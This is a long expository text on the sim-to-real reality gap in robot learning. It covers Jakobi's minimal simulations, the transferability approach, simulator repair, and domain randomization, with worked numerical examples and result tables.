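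Testing each controller over several trials is essential, because a poor controller can score well by chance. Suppose a robot has to turn towards a light that appears at random on its left or right. A controller that always turns left has a one in four chance of a perfect score over two trials, but only about one in a thousand over ten. A genetic algorithm tests many thousands of controllers, so with only two trials it would repeatedly select some that succeeded by luck.

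The variation also has to occur between trials, not only within them, partly because noise tends to cancel out when the simulator draws it afresh at every step. Suppose one wheel runs 0.5 cm per second too fast throughout a 15-second trial. It travels 7.5 cm too far, so the robot curves into a wall unless the controller corrects its course. If an error of the same size instead has a random sign at each of the trial's 150 steps, the total is typically about 0.6 cm, and a controller that drives straight without using its sensors may still succeed.

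The other reason is that a controller can come to depend on noise that is always present, as the light seeker did. Jakobi explains that the doubled noise was present in every trial, so the controllers were exposed to only one, incorrect version of the sensors. Some noise within trials is still necessary because real sensors are noisy, but its level should change from one trial to the next.

### A T-maze made of two corridors

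Jakobi first tested the method on a task that requires memory. A Khepera robot drives down a corridor and passes a light on one side. When it reaches a T-junction, it must turn towards the side where the light was.

The simulator, which Jakobi calls a minimal simulation, used an endless corridor twice to represent a maze with a T-junction. This worked because a Khepera's infrared sensors reach only about 8 cm, so almost everywhere in the maze their readings are the same as in a straight corridor. Jakobi modelled the corridor with two look-up tables and about 300 lines of code. When the robot had travelled a set distance, the program rotated it by 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of the second corridor, where it faced a wall with open space to the left and right, as it would at a real junction.

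The simulated robot also had a solid wall behind it, where a real maze has the opening of the first corridor. Jakobi treated this wall as an implementation aspect and made the sensor readings from it useless by setting them very high in some trials and low or completely random in others.

The program also drew new values for these quantities at the start of every trial:

| Quantity | Range | Part of the simulator |
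|---|---|---|
| Side of the light | Left or right | Implementation |
| Width of the corridors | 13 to 23 cm | Implementation |
| Starting direction | Up to 22.5° either side of straight ahead | Implementation |
| Length of the lit stretch | 2 to 12 cm | Implementation |
| Length of the first corridor | 40 to 60 cm | Implementation |
| Constant error in wheel speed | Up to about 1 cm per second | Base set |
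| Distance at which an infrared reading reaches its maximum | About 4 to 6 cm | Base set |
| Distance at which an infrared reading falls to zero | About 7 to 10 cm | Base set |

The base set was crude even with these variations. For example, the simulated robot had no momentum, and Jakobi chose one constant in the sensor model "fairly arbitrarily".

A genetic algorithm evolved networks of ten neurons and scored each one over ten trials. Good controllers appeared within about 1,000 generations, which took four hours on a workstation and would have taken more than 17 months on a real robot. Jakobi loaded a typical controller onto a Khepera robot and ran it 20 times in each of three mazes, with corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide. It succeeded in all 60 trials.

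Sixty successes in a row are impressive for such a crude simulator, but they come from one controller, whose true failure rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent. They also don't show how often the method produces a controller this good.

The 11 cm corridor was outside the training range of 13 to 23 cm, but it was probably a mild out-of-distribution test, because the close walls left the robot little room to stray. The 23 cm corridor was within the range but looks harder, because the robot's paths varied more there and it sometimes had to turn more than 90 degrees at the junction.

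### A camera under flashing lights

The second test was a visual task for the Sussex gantry robot, a camera assembly that hangs from a frame and moves around an arena as if it had wheels. The robot had to approach a white triangle on a black wall and avoid a white square beside it.

In 1994, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff took about 36 hours to evolve controllers for this task on the robot itself. The controllers were about 80 per cent reliable, but only under certain lighting, and they failed if someone opened the blinds. When the group later hung up lamps that flashed at different frequencies, the controllers failed completely. Like Thompson's circuit, they had adapted to the physical conditions in which they evolved.

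Jakobi made no attempt to simulate the flashing lights. The base set included only the ranges in which a pixel's brightness would fall, on a scale from 0 to 15. A pixel that pointed at a black wall returned a value from 0 to 13, and one that pointed at a white shape returned 14 or 15. Exactly where a value fell within its range was an implementation aspect. At the start of each trial, the simulator chose one of three rules for it:

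- Each pixel's value changed at random over time.
- Each pixel's value changed when the robot turned.
- Every pixel in the same range had one value, which stayed fixed for the whole trial.

In Jakobi's simulation, pixels that pointed at the floor or the ceiling could return any value from 0 to 15, so they were useless to a controller. Jakobi also varied the angle of the camera, the corners of the shapes, the robot's momentum and its wheel speeds. These variations had to be fairly large because the real robot had a warped mirror, loose drive belts and motors that sometimes seized up.

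A typical controller took nearly 6,000 generations to evolve, or about 12 hours of computing. On the real robot, with the disco lights on, the controller reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials when the triangle was on the right and 97 of 100 when it was on the left. One of the five failures happened while Jakobi was polishing the rails and blocking the light. In three others, the robot spun past the triangle and ran out of time.

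The improvement over the 1994 controllers can't be credited to the simulator alone, because Jakobi also used a new kind of network and changed the genetic algorithm. He had first tried the original versions, which would have allowed a direct comparison, but repeated runs produced no reliable controller. He concluded that the old networks could not cope with so much variation.

### Eight legs and no random variation

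Jakobi's *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998) applied minimal simulation to an eight-legged robot with 16 motors. The controller had to make the robot walk forwards, turn away from objects that its infrared sensors detected, and back away from anything it bumped into.

A full physical model would need to predict what happens when the robot's legs collide or pull against each other, or when its belly drags on the floor. Jakobi left this out because none of it happens when the robot walks well. The simulator only had to be accurate for good walking, provided that bad walking did not receive a high score.

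The model of movement was very simple. Each leg added to the speed of its side of the robot in proportion to how far it moved and how low it was. Suppose two legs on one side each move forward by 0.1 units at 0.8 of full lowness, while the other two each move back by 0.1 at 0.2 of full lowness. The speed of that side is

$$2 \times (0.1 \times 0.8) - 2 \times (0.1 \times 0.2) = 0.12$$

This is physically wrong, since a leg in the air can't push the robot in either direction. But a controller gets the highest speed by pressing down the legs that move in the useful direction and lifting the others, which is also how a real robot should walk. Penalties for losing balance and dragging the belly ruled out other ways of scoring well.

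The simulator could therefore be very inaccurate for bad gaits, as long as those gaits still scored poorly. By contrast, the sliding gaits that van Diggelen evolved scored well in simulation.

Reliable controllers evolved in almost every run, within about 3,500 generations. They made the real robot walk, turn and back away satisfactorily. Jakobi gives no measurements, because the robot had no sensors to record its leg positions, and he describes the result as a "bald statement of fact".

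This experiment does not support random variation, because Jakobi did not need any to make the controllers transfer. Small differences between simulation and reality made the walk a little faster or jerkier, but it was still good enough. Controllers transferred even when a bug in the program applied the penalty for losing balance more or less at random. The experiment supports modelling only the movements that matter, on a task that tolerates a good deal of error.

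### What to vary, and by how much

The main objection to Jakobi's method is that it doesn't specify what to vary or by how much. Jakobi says that the guidelines are "not a step-by-step recipe", and that implementation aspects can be subtle and hard to spot. In the T-maze, he had to notice that the simulated wall behind the robot was wrong. If he had missed this error, a controller could have learned to use it. For many walking robots, it is also hard to know in advance which movements matter.

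The amount of variation can be just as hard to choose. Take again a stepping gait that always moves at 5 cm per second and a sliding gait that reaches 7 on a slippery floor but only 1 on the real, rough one. If a share $p$ of the simulated trials have slippery floors, the sliding gait averages

$$7p + 1(1 - p) = 1 + 6p$$

This average is more than 5 whenever $p$ is above two-thirds. A designer who varied the friction but made 80 per cent of the floors slippery would still get the sliding gait, with an average of 5.8. Jakobi looks for controllers that score well in every trial, which would exclude the sliding gait. But a genetic algorithm that selects by average score won't necessarily select a controller that does well in every trial.

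Jakobi accepts that too much variation will prevent any reliable controller from evolving, as happened with the original gantry networks. The limit depends on the network and the algorithm as well as the task. A very inaccurate simulator might therefore need more variation than evolution can handle, so the claim that inaccuracy doesn't matter holds only if evolution can still find a reliable controller.

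The hypothesis is also difficult to refute. If a controller scores reliably in simulation but fails on the robot, one can always say that the designer overlooked an implementation aspect or varied the base set too little. Jakobi presents it as a methodology rather than a claim that one experiment could settle, and proposes to judge it by whether controllers transfer. The T-maze and gantry results are encouraging by that standard. But neither experiment included controllers evolved in the same simulator without the variation, so they don't show how much the variation contributed.

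Even when the method works, a minimal simulation limits the chance that evolution will discover something useful that the designer had not thought of, as Meeden points out. Jakobi acknowledges this and cites Thompson's circuit as a fine example of what evolution can find when it has access to real physics. But he regards the restriction as partly an advantage, because a controller that can't use the peculiarities of one environment should work in others.

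The approach continued after these early experiments as domain randomization. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) traces it back to Jakobi's work, and Aljalbout and colleagues still count it among the most widely used remedies for the reality gap.

### Ten boats in open water

The evolved controllers that Hasselmann and colleagues tested on e-puck swarms did little better than a random walk on the real robots, even though the simulator included noise and randomized starting conditions. Duarte, Costa and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots*, had much more success with a swarm of up to ten small boats. They evolved the controllers with NEAT, one of the algorithms that failed on the e-pucks.

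Each boat was 60 cm long, cost about 300 euros and had a GPS receiver and a compass. It broadcast its position every second to other boats within 40 metres. The simulator treated the boats as circles moving on a flat surface. It used a model of motion based on measurements of a single boat and did not simulate fluid dynamics.

Duarte and colleagues added noise to the simulation by varying properties such as a boat's top speed between trials, changing sensor errors at every step, and simulating a current that pushed the boats around. They also varied the number of boats, from five to ten, and their starting positions from trial to trial. They scored each controller over ten trials. For each of four tasks, they ran evolution ten times, retested the best controllers in 100 simulations, and picked the top three.

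They tested the controllers on a semi-enclosed body of water in Lisbon, connected to the river Tagus, with winds of 15 to 40 km per hour. The boats drifted at an average of 0.2 metres per second, twice the value in the simulator. In the main tests, eight boats took part:

| Task | What the boats had to do | Result on the water |
|---|---|---|
| Homing | Travel together to a series of points | All three controllers did about as well as in simulation |
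| Dispersion | Keep 20 metres from the nearest boat | The best controller was off by about 2 metres, against about 1 in simulation, and the other two did considerably worse |
| Clustering | Gather in one group | One controller did better than in simulation, one about the same and one worse |
| Area monitoring | Keep covering a marked area | The one controller tested did significantly better than in simulation |

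Some of the real boats were up to 20 per cent faster than the simulated ones, and a faster boat covers more water in the same time, so the better score in area monitoring doesn't mean that the controller worked better in reality. The difference in speed between the fastest and slowest boats reached 0.6 metres per second, compared with 0.1 in simulation. GPS readings were often wrong. Motors also stopped from time to time, which the simulator had not included, but the swarm as a whole kept working.

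The controllers also worked despite some changes in swarm size. In all three clustering attempts, four boats formed a single group, although this was one fewer than the smallest swarm used in training. In a monitoring test, the researchers removed four of the eight boats after five minutes and added two after ten. The area covered fell and rose roughly in proportion to the number of boats.

Duarte and colleagues attribute much of the transfer's success to the noise and the varied conditions. They may be right, but they did not evolve any controllers without noise for comparison, and most tests had only a few runs.

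The tasks may also have been easier to transfer than the e-puck missions. Unlike the e-pucks, the boats had no walls to get stuck against, and evolution penalized any controller that let two boats come within 3 metres of each other, so controllers couldn't gain much from a poor model of contact. The boats also located each other by GPS rather than with short-range sensors.

Dispersion transferred less well because it depended on a movement that the simulator got wrong. The simulated boats held their positions by moving slowly in small circles, but the real boats made larger circles with the same controllers and tended to leave their positions. Evolution produced this behavior despite the noise in the simulator. For later work, Duarte and colleagues considered improving the model of how the boats move, or selecting controllers whose movements transfer well to the real robots.

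## Testing on the real robot during evolution

Both remedies that Duarte and colleagues considered for their boats need data from the real robot. Researchers can use such data to learn which controllers the simulator gets wrong and steer evolution away from them, or to correct the simulator. Either way, they can run only a few real trials. *Physical Scaffolding Accelerates the Evolution of Robot Behavior* (Buckingham and Bongard, 2017) cites a run of 500 trials on an AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot dog, that took about 25 hours, whereas evolution in simulation often uses many thousands of trials.

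### Two maps of one robot

Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux in Paris chose the first option, which they call the transferability approach. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) explains it with a four-legged robot that has eight motors. Each motor swings back and forth in a sine wave, and the whole gait is defined by two numbers between 0 and 1, one that shifts the centre of the swing and one that sets its size. Fitness is the distance the robot covers in 10 seconds.

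When gaits evolved only in simulation, the best ones covered an average of 1,294 mm there but only 411 mm on the real robot. The real distances also varied far more between the ten runs, with a standard deviation of 425 mm compared with 55 mm in simulation.

Because a gait has only two parameters, Mouret and colleagues could map nearly all the possible gaits. They ran 5,500 trials in simulation and 5,500 on the real robot, and the real trials added up to more than 15 hours of walking. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one. Some gaits scored very well in simulation and very badly in reality, so an ordinary search could easily end up with one of them. But many others covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and in reality, about as far as hand-tuned gaits, and looked much the same in each.

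Mouret and colleagues concluded that a simulator can be accurate for some gaits even if it is very inaccurate for others. Their simulator was least accurate for slipping feet and for unstable gaits, in which small errors grow quickly. Evolution therefore doesn't need a perfect simulator if it can find a good gait among those simulated accurately.

### Learning where the simulator is wrong

The approach rests on the hypothesis that simulated fitness and transferability conflict, so it treats them as two separate objectives.

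To measure transferability, one runs the same controller in simulation and on the robot and compares the results. The difference is the simulation-to-reality disparity. For the quadruped, Mouret and colleagues tracked the centre of the robot's body and added up the squared distances between its simulated and real positions:

$$D(x) = \sum_t \left\lVert c_{\text{sim}}(x,t) - c_{\text{real}}(x,t) \right\rVert^2$$

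Here $x$ is the controller and $c(x,t)$ is the position of the body's centre at time $t$. A low disparity means the controller transfers well. Comparing only the distances covered would miss some errors, because a robot that veers left in simulation and right in reality may cover the same distance both times.

Measuring the disparity of every controller would take thousands of real trials, so the approach uses a surrogate model, a cheap formula that predicts the disparity from the few trials available. Mouret and colleagues used inverse distance weighting, which averages the measured disparities and gives more weight to controllers that resemble the new one. In a common version, the weight is one divided by the squared distance between the two controllers. Suppose a new gait is at distance 1 from a tested gait with a disparity of 2, and at distance 2 from another with a disparity of 12. The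 weights are 1 and ¼, so the prediction is

$$\frac{1 \times 2 + \tfrac14 \times 12}{1 + \tfrac14} = 4$$

The model calculates the distance between two gaits from how they behave in simulation, not from their parameters. It uses three features: how far the robot walked, the average height of its body, and the direction it faced at the end. These features make some simulator errors easy to detect. In many simulators, for example, robots bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, so a model could learn that gaits with a very high average body height don't transfer.

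The whole procedure works like this:

1. Test a few controllers on the real robot and measure their disparities.
2. Evolve a population of 40 controllers in simulation, scoring each on its simulated fitness and its predicted disparity.
3. Every 20 generations, test one controller on the real robot and update the surrogate model. Choose the controller that differs most from the rest of the population.
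4. After 200 generations, discard the controllers whose predicted transferability is below a chosen limit, and deploy the one with the highest simulated fitness among the rest.

The procedure takes about ten real trials. Step 3 picks an unusual controller rather than the best one because another trial of a familiar gait would add little information. The trials still concentrate on useful gaits because the population moves towards high fitness as it evolves.

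### Three gaits on a Pareto front

The algorithm has to maximize fitness and minimize disparity at the same time. One controller dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. The controllers that no other controller dominates form the Pareto front.

Take three invented gaits, and let the disparity simply be the difference between simulated and real speed, in cm per second:

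| Gait | Simulated speed | Real speed | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Stepping | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Creeping | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Selecting a gait by simulated speed alone yields the sliding gait, and selecting by disparity alone yields the creeping gait. Both move at only 1 cm per second on the real robot.

All three gaits are on the Pareto front, because each has a lower disparity than any faster gait. A fourth gait with a simulated speed of 4 and a disparity of 2 would not be on the front, because stepping is faster in simulation and has a lower disparity. If the designer accepts only disparities of up to 2, sliding is excluded and stepping is the fastest gait left, so the robot walks at 4.5 cm per second instead of 1.

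The result depends on that limit, since 0.3 would select creeping and 6 would select sliding again, but the designer can choose it after seeing the trade-offs. NSGA-II, the genetic algorithm that Mouret and colleagues used, favours controllers on the front and, among those, the ones with few close neighbours. This keeps a range of trade-offs in the population.

### Ten trials on two robots

On the quadruped, gaits from the transferability approach covered about the same distance in reality as in simulation. They also walked significantly farther on the real robot than gaits from the other methods that Mouret and colleagues tried, with at least ten runs for each method:

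- **Simulation only.** This produced the large gap described above.
- **Simulation, then local search.** Ten small steps of adjustment on the real robot improved the gaits significantly but left them much worse than those from the transferability approach.
- **Evolution on the robot.** A population of four gaits evolved for five generations, using 20 real trials.
- **A surrogate model of fitness.** This predicted the real distance directly instead of the disparity. It did better than simulation alone, but not significantly better than evolution on the robot.

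Much of the real map was a large area of low fitness, where small steps do not improve fitness. Local search probably struggled because it often started there.

Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017), in *20 Years of Reality Gap*, report that simulated and real fitness differed by under 10 per cent for good gaits evolved with the transferability approach, and by over 100 per cent for the best gaits evolved in simulation alone. The approach gave up some speed for this reliability. It found neither the best possible gaits in simulation nor the best possible gaits in reality, both of which covered about 1,500 mm.

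The second experiment used an e-puck, the two-wheeled robot from the swarm studies, in a navigation task based on Jakobi's T-maze. Mouret and colleagues report similar results. *The Transferability Approach* by Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013), the full account of both experiments, concludes that about ten real trials were enough on either robot to find efficient controllers that transferred well. Its comparisons include a noise-based method inspired by Jakobi's minimal simulations. Such a method depends on what the designer chose to vary, so a comparison with one version is weak evidence about noise in general.

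Mouret and colleagues acknowledge that the quadruped problem was simple, with two parameters and many good gaits. Ten trials cover the possible settings of two parameters much better than those of a network with thousands of weights. The surrogate model partly avoids this problem because it uses three features of behaviour, regardless of how many weights the controller has. But it would predict the same disparity for two gaits that match on distance, height and heading, even if only one of them relies on sliding feet.

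### Repairing the simulator

Josh Bongard and Hod Lipson at Cornell University used real trials to correct the simulator. Their estimation-exploration algorithm, which they describe in *Automated Robot Function Recovery after Unanticipated Failure or Environmental Change* (2004), evolves the controller and the simulator in turn:

1. Evolve a controller in the current simulator.
2. Run the best controller once on the target robot and record its sensor readings.
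3. Evolve changes to the simulator, favouring those that best reproduce the readings from every trial so far.
4. Return to step 1 with the improved simulator.

Bongard and Lipson used a simulated four-legged robot as the target instead of a real one, so they knew which hidden change the algorithm should find. For example, they weakened a motor, broke off a leg or tilted the ground. The algorithm could make six types of change to its own simulator, up to four at a time. They ran it ten times in each of 13 situations.

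In most situations, the algorithm restored the robot's ability to walk with four trials on the target. A comparison run that evolved controllers directly on a similar damaged robot took 3,550 trials and recovered only 80 per cent of the original performance.

The algorithm's success depended heavily on how it compared simulation with reality. An earlier version compared only the distances travelled and failed to restore walking in five situations, mostly partial failures such as a motor at half strength. The new version compared sensor readings over the first 20 steps of a 1,000-step trial and succeeded in all five. Small errors grow as a legged robot moves, so even a nearly correct simulator soon predicts a different path. Early readings are more informative because the simulated and real paths have not yet diverged.

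Three of the 13 situations involved changes that the simulator could not represent. For instance, it could make a body part heavier but not lighter. In these cases, neither version produced a statistically significant recovery on average.

Controllers can transfer well from a repaired simulator even if some of its estimates are inaccurate. *Evolutionary Robotics for Legged Machines* (Lipson, Bongard and colleagues, 2006) describes a test in which the algorithm had to estimate the delays of a robot's eight sensors and the masses of its nine body parts. Over 50 runs, it estimated the delays well and the masses less well. Controllers from the original simulator had made the target robot move randomly without getting anywhere, but those from the repaired simulator transferred smoothly.

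*Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) later applied the method to a real four-legged robot. The robot inferred the structure of its body from how its sensors responded to its movements, then used that model to find a way of walking. According to Scientific American, it kept 15 competing models of itself and, if a movement left it tilted to the left, discarded those that had not predicted the tilt. Such a trial is useful only if the models predict different outcomes. The general form of the method, presented in *Nonlinear System Identification Using Coevolution of Models and Tests* (Bongard and Lipson, 2005), therefore evolves a second population to find informative tests. The transferability approach also chooses trials for what they reveal, but it looks for controllers that differ from one another rather than for models that disagree.

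### Back to Reality

Juan Cristóbal Zagal and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar at the University of Chile used their Back to Reality method to make AIBO robots walk faster in robot football. The method alternates between learning in simulation, learning on the robot and adjusting the simulator. In *UCHILSIM* (2005), they adjusted 20 gait parameters and 12 simulator parameters, including friction, body masses, motor strength and gravity. They let gravity vary, which suggests that they cared more about matching the robot's behaviour than about finding the true physical values.

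The experiment had four stages:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| A genetic algorithm evolves gaits in the original simulator | The best gait reaches 20 cm per second on the real robot |
| Another genetic algorithm adjusts the simulator to match the real speeds of ten gaits | The remaining discrepancy is 2 cm per second |
| The real robot improves the best gait by policy-gradient learning | 23.5 cm per second |
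| The genetic algorithm continues from that gait in the repaired simulator | 24.7 cm per second on the real robot |

Most of the improvement after the first stage came from learning on the real robot, which added 3.5 cm per second. The final search in the repaired simulator added at most 1.2 cm per second, and Zagal and Ruiz-del-Solar did not repeat that search in the original simulator for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that the whole cycle can improve a gait, but not how much the repair contributed.

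Back to Reality also uses less information from each trial than Bongard and Lipson's algorithm. It adapts the simulator using only the difference between real and simulated fitness, as Zagal and Ruiz-del-Solar explain in *Combining simulation and reality in evolutionary robotics* (2007), where they also apply the method to kicking a ball. This is convenient because the robot's movements don't have to be recorded. But with ten gaits, the method had only ten speed differences with which to set 12 parameters, so very different settings might have matched the data about equally well, and some of them could then give bad predictions for the next gait. The earlier version of Bongard and Lipson's algorithm also compared only one number per trial, and it could not diagnose partial failures.

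### When to avoid errors and when to repair them

The transferability approach avoids gaits that the simulator models badly, so it works only if at least one of the remaining gaits is good. The quadruped had many such gaits. On a task where every good solution depends on something the simulator gets wrong, such as sliding, the approach would find only controllers that transfer badly or barely do the task. It can also miss a gait that works well in reality but scores badly in simulation.

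Repair can help in both cases, but only if some setting of the simulator comes close enough to reality. A few trials may be enough to correct a wrong friction value. But if the simulator leaves out air resistance, no friction value will make it accurate for a fast-moving robot, although one might happen to fit the trials already run. In the three failures in Bongard and Lipson's experiment, the simulator likewise had no setting that came close enough to reality.

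Mouret and colleagues argue that learning where a simulator is inaccurate is easier than repairing it. A simple rule, such as a maximum leg speed, might exclude most of the gaits that don't transfer. Repairing the simulator for those gaits could require a good model of slipping feet, which is hard to learn from a few trials. The argument is plausible for walking, but it assumes that the failures follow a simple pattern. If a single wrong parameter affects nearly every gait, repairing the simulator may well be easier.

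A repaired simulator can also become inaccurate again. It matches the robot's behavior with the controllers tested so far, but the next search may find new controllers that exploit its remaining errors. Bongard and Lipson's algorithm therefore returns to the robot after each search instead of repairing the simulator once. Ligot and Birattari saw a similar problem when they trained controllers in the simulator they had previously used only for testing.

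Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis doubt that simulators will ever be both fast enough for evolution and accurate enough to close the gap easily. They would prefer simulators that also report how confident they are in each score. A simulator could repeat a trial with different friction values, for example, and treat a large spread in the scores as a warning. This needs no real trials, but it can only detect errors in quantities that the designer thought to vary. They also suggest a shared database of real results from many users of the same simulator, which could reveal errors that nobody had anticipated.

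This kind of method can also use a slow but accurate test other than a real trial. *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, by Pinville, Koos and colleagues, deals with controllers that must work in contexts they did not meet during evolution. Mouret and colleagues explain that a few contexts take the place of the simulator here, and many contexts take the place of reality. Buckingham and Bongard evolved robots first in a fast, crude simulator and then in a slow, detailed one. With the same computing budget, these robots did better in the detailed simulator than robots evolved there from the start, but only when the task was hard enough.

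### The same methods without evolution

Most of this method doesn't depend on evolving the controller. The disparity measure requires only two trials of the same controller, and the surrogate model doesn't use any information about how that controller was trained. PPO could also use the surrogate model, for example by subtracting a multiple of the predicted disparity from the reward at the end of each trial.

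Evolution does have a practical advantage over PPO because its population can hold many trade-offs at once. PPO trains a single controller, so someone would have to choose the penalty for disparity in advance. With the three invented gaits, a penalty of 0.2 per unit of disparity makes sliding the best, with a score of 5.8 to stepping's 4.9. Raising the penalty to 0.5 makes stepping the best, by 4.75 to 4. Finding a suitable penalty might take several training runs, whereas NSGA-II can produce both gaits in one.

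Repairing a simulator does not require a population of controllers. Back to Reality already combined evolution with gradient-based training, although the policy-gradient method it used on the robot varied the gait's parameters rather than individual actions, which made it closer to an evolution strategy than to PPO.

*Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018) describes a similar method for reinforcement learning. It trains a controller across a range of simulator settings and runs it on the real robot, then shifts the range to bring the controller's simulated behaviour closer to its real behaviour and trains again. The method can work with partial observations of the real scene and calculates rewards only in simulation, whereas Back to Reality has to measure the real fitness of each gait it compares.

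## Randomized simulators for gradient-trained controllers

Domain randomization usually trains a controller without real trials. The designer picks a range for each simulator setting in advance and trains one controller across all the combinations, hoping that the real robot resembles some of them closely enough. The method in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* also uses a range of simulator settings, but shifts it using real trials.

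### An average over many simulators

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, express the goal as a formula. Let $\mu$ be a list of simulator settings, such as masses and friction, and let $\rho$ be the distribution from which the program draws them. Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximize

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \rho}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid \theta, \mu)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right]\right]$$

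Here $\tau$ is one trial and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The inner average is the controller's expected score in one simulator, and the outer average covers all the simulators $\rho$ can produce.

The program draws a new $\mu$ at the start of each trial, and training otherwise goes on as usual. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a change in the weights has to raise the average score. Suppose dragging its feet gains a robot 3 points on slippery floors and loses it 5 on rough ones, and both floors are equally common. The average effect is −1, so training pushes the controller towards lifting its feet.

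This is close to what Jakobi did with evolved controllers in the 1990s:

| | Jakobi's method | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A high average score over several trials, ideally with no failures | A high average score over all the random simulators |
| Physical settings | New values for each trial | Mostly new values for each trial |
| Sensor noise | Changes at every step, at a level that differs between trials | Changes at every step, sometimes with an added error that lasts the whole trial |
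| Size of the variation | Large for features the controller should ignore, small for those it should tolerate | One list of ranges, usually without this division |
| Simulator | A small program written for one task | A general physics engine, often calibrated to the robot |
| Computing | One workstation | Often thousands of simulated robots in parallel |

Without Jakobi's division, the width of each range instead determines which features a network can rely on. If a block appears in every possible colour, colour doesn't help the network find it, so the network learns to ignore colour. If the block's size varies by only 5 per cent, the network can still rely on its approximate size. But Jakobi's division also required the designer to ask which features of the simulator had no basis in reality. A designer working from a list of physics settings doesn't have to ask this, and the list includes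 only what the physics engine lets the designer change.

Training also uses more simulation now. *MorFiC* (2026), which trains controllers for four-legged robots, runs 4,096 simulations in parallel for 400 million time steps. This takes about two hours on a laptop's graphics processor, half as long as Jakobi's workstation needed for a T-maze controller.

### Random textures and a pushed puck

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to camera images by training a network to locate an object on a table from a single webcam picture. The training images came from a simple renderer that covered every surface in random colours, gradients or checks. The renderer also varied the lights and the camera position, and placed up to ten other objects on the table.

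On real images, the network was off by about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot arm that used its estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy depended heavily on what the simulator varied. When the training images contained no other objects, the error on cluttered real tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm.

This was evidence about vision rather than control, because the network learned from labelled images and ordinary planning software moved the arm. Peng and colleagues then randomized the physics for a controller that had to push a puck to within 7 cm of a target. They varied 95 settings, some over wide ranges. The mass of each part of the arm ranged from a quarter to four times its normal value, and the friction of the puck ranged from 0.1 to 5. The time between actions varied at every step, as a simple model of delays in the real arm.

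They trained the controllers by backpropagation with a relative of PPO that also learns from stored trials. These are the success rates:

| Network | Randomized training | Simulation | Real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | Yes | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Given the last eight states and actions | Yes | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Without memory | Yes | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Without memory | No | 51% | 0% | 10 |

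The simulated tests used random settings for every network, which is why the last one already did badly there. The two networks without memory give the best measure of randomization's effect. On the real arm, the one trained with randomization scored 67 per cent and the one trained without it scored 0. The network that scored 89 per cent also had memory, so comparing it with the one that scored 0 would mix the benefit of memory with that of randomization.

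Peng and colleagues also trained networks with memory while keeping one setting fixed at a time. Success on the real arm fell to 64 per cent with fixed masses, 48 per cent with fixed puck friction, 29 per cent with a constant time between actions, and 25 per cent without sensor noise. Each figure comes from 12 to 27 trials, so their exact order is uncertain, but delays and noise seem to have mattered at least as much as the physical properties that people usually associate with the reality gap.

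### A robot hand with and without randomization

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2018) used PPO to train a controller for a five-fingered robot hand. The hand had to turn a block to one random orientation after another without dropping it. A trial ended after 50 successes, a drop, or 80 seconds without reaching the next goal.

The team randomized friction, masses, motor strength and gravity. They also added effects that the physics engine left out, including delays, slack in the motors and small random pushes on the block. They didn't give the controller readings from the hand's touch sensors, which measure fluid pressure in the fingertips and so also respond to temperature and the weather. Leaving out these readings is simpler than Jakobi's earlier method of making unreliable camera pixels random in simulation, but has the same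 purpose.

To find out which variations were necessary, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained further controllers with some of them missing and ran each one ten times on the real hand:

| Left out of training | Median successes in a row |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 |
| Sensor noise | 8.5 |
| Random physics settings | 2 |
| Effects missing from the physics engine | 2 |
| All of these | 0 |

Neither Jakobi's T-maze experiment nor the boat experiment by Duarte and colleagues included a comparison of this kind. The results varied widely, from 1 to 50 successes for the fully randomized controller, but the team alternated between controllers during testing, so wear on the hand is unlikely to explain the differences between them.

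Randomization did not close the gap between simulation and the real robot. The same controller had a median score of 50 in simulation, the maximum. The team also tried a sphere but never managed more than a few rotations in a row. They suggest this may be partly because they had not randomized any of the settings that affect rolling.

Randomization also made training take much longer. Without it, the controller needed about 3 years of simulated experience, which took 1.5 hours on a large computing cluster. With full randomization, it needed about 100 years of experience to perform equally well, which took 50 hours.

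### Ranges that widen automatically

A year later, the team ran the 2018 controller on the hand again, and its median fell from 13 to 2. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, think it fell because the hardware and the simulator had both changed. Ranges tuned manually for one robot can evidently go out of date.

Their remedy, automatic domain randomization, sets the ranges during training:

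1. Start with a single simulator, calibrated to the real hand.
2. Pick one setting and fix it at the upper or lower end of its current range. Draw the other settings at random.
3. Run the controller in a number of such simulators and average its successes.
4. If the average is above a chosen threshold, widen the range at that end. If it is below a lower threshold, narrow it.
5. Continue training on the new ranges, and repeat.

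Automatic randomization made the ranges much wider than the ones set by hand. In 2018, the block's size had varied by 5 per cent in either direction. By the end of automatic randomization, it varied by about 16 per cent, and gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared. The controller also learned faster when the ranges widened gradually than when they were wide from the start.

With equal training time and the same network, the controller trained with automatic ranges had a median of 11.5 successes with the block on the real hand, compared with 1 for the controller trained with the manually set ranges from 2018. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the manual ranges, because nobody had retuned them for the altered hand. It shows that automatic ranges avoid the need for retuning, but not that they would outperform well-tuned manual ranges. The designer must still decide which simulator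 settings to randomize.

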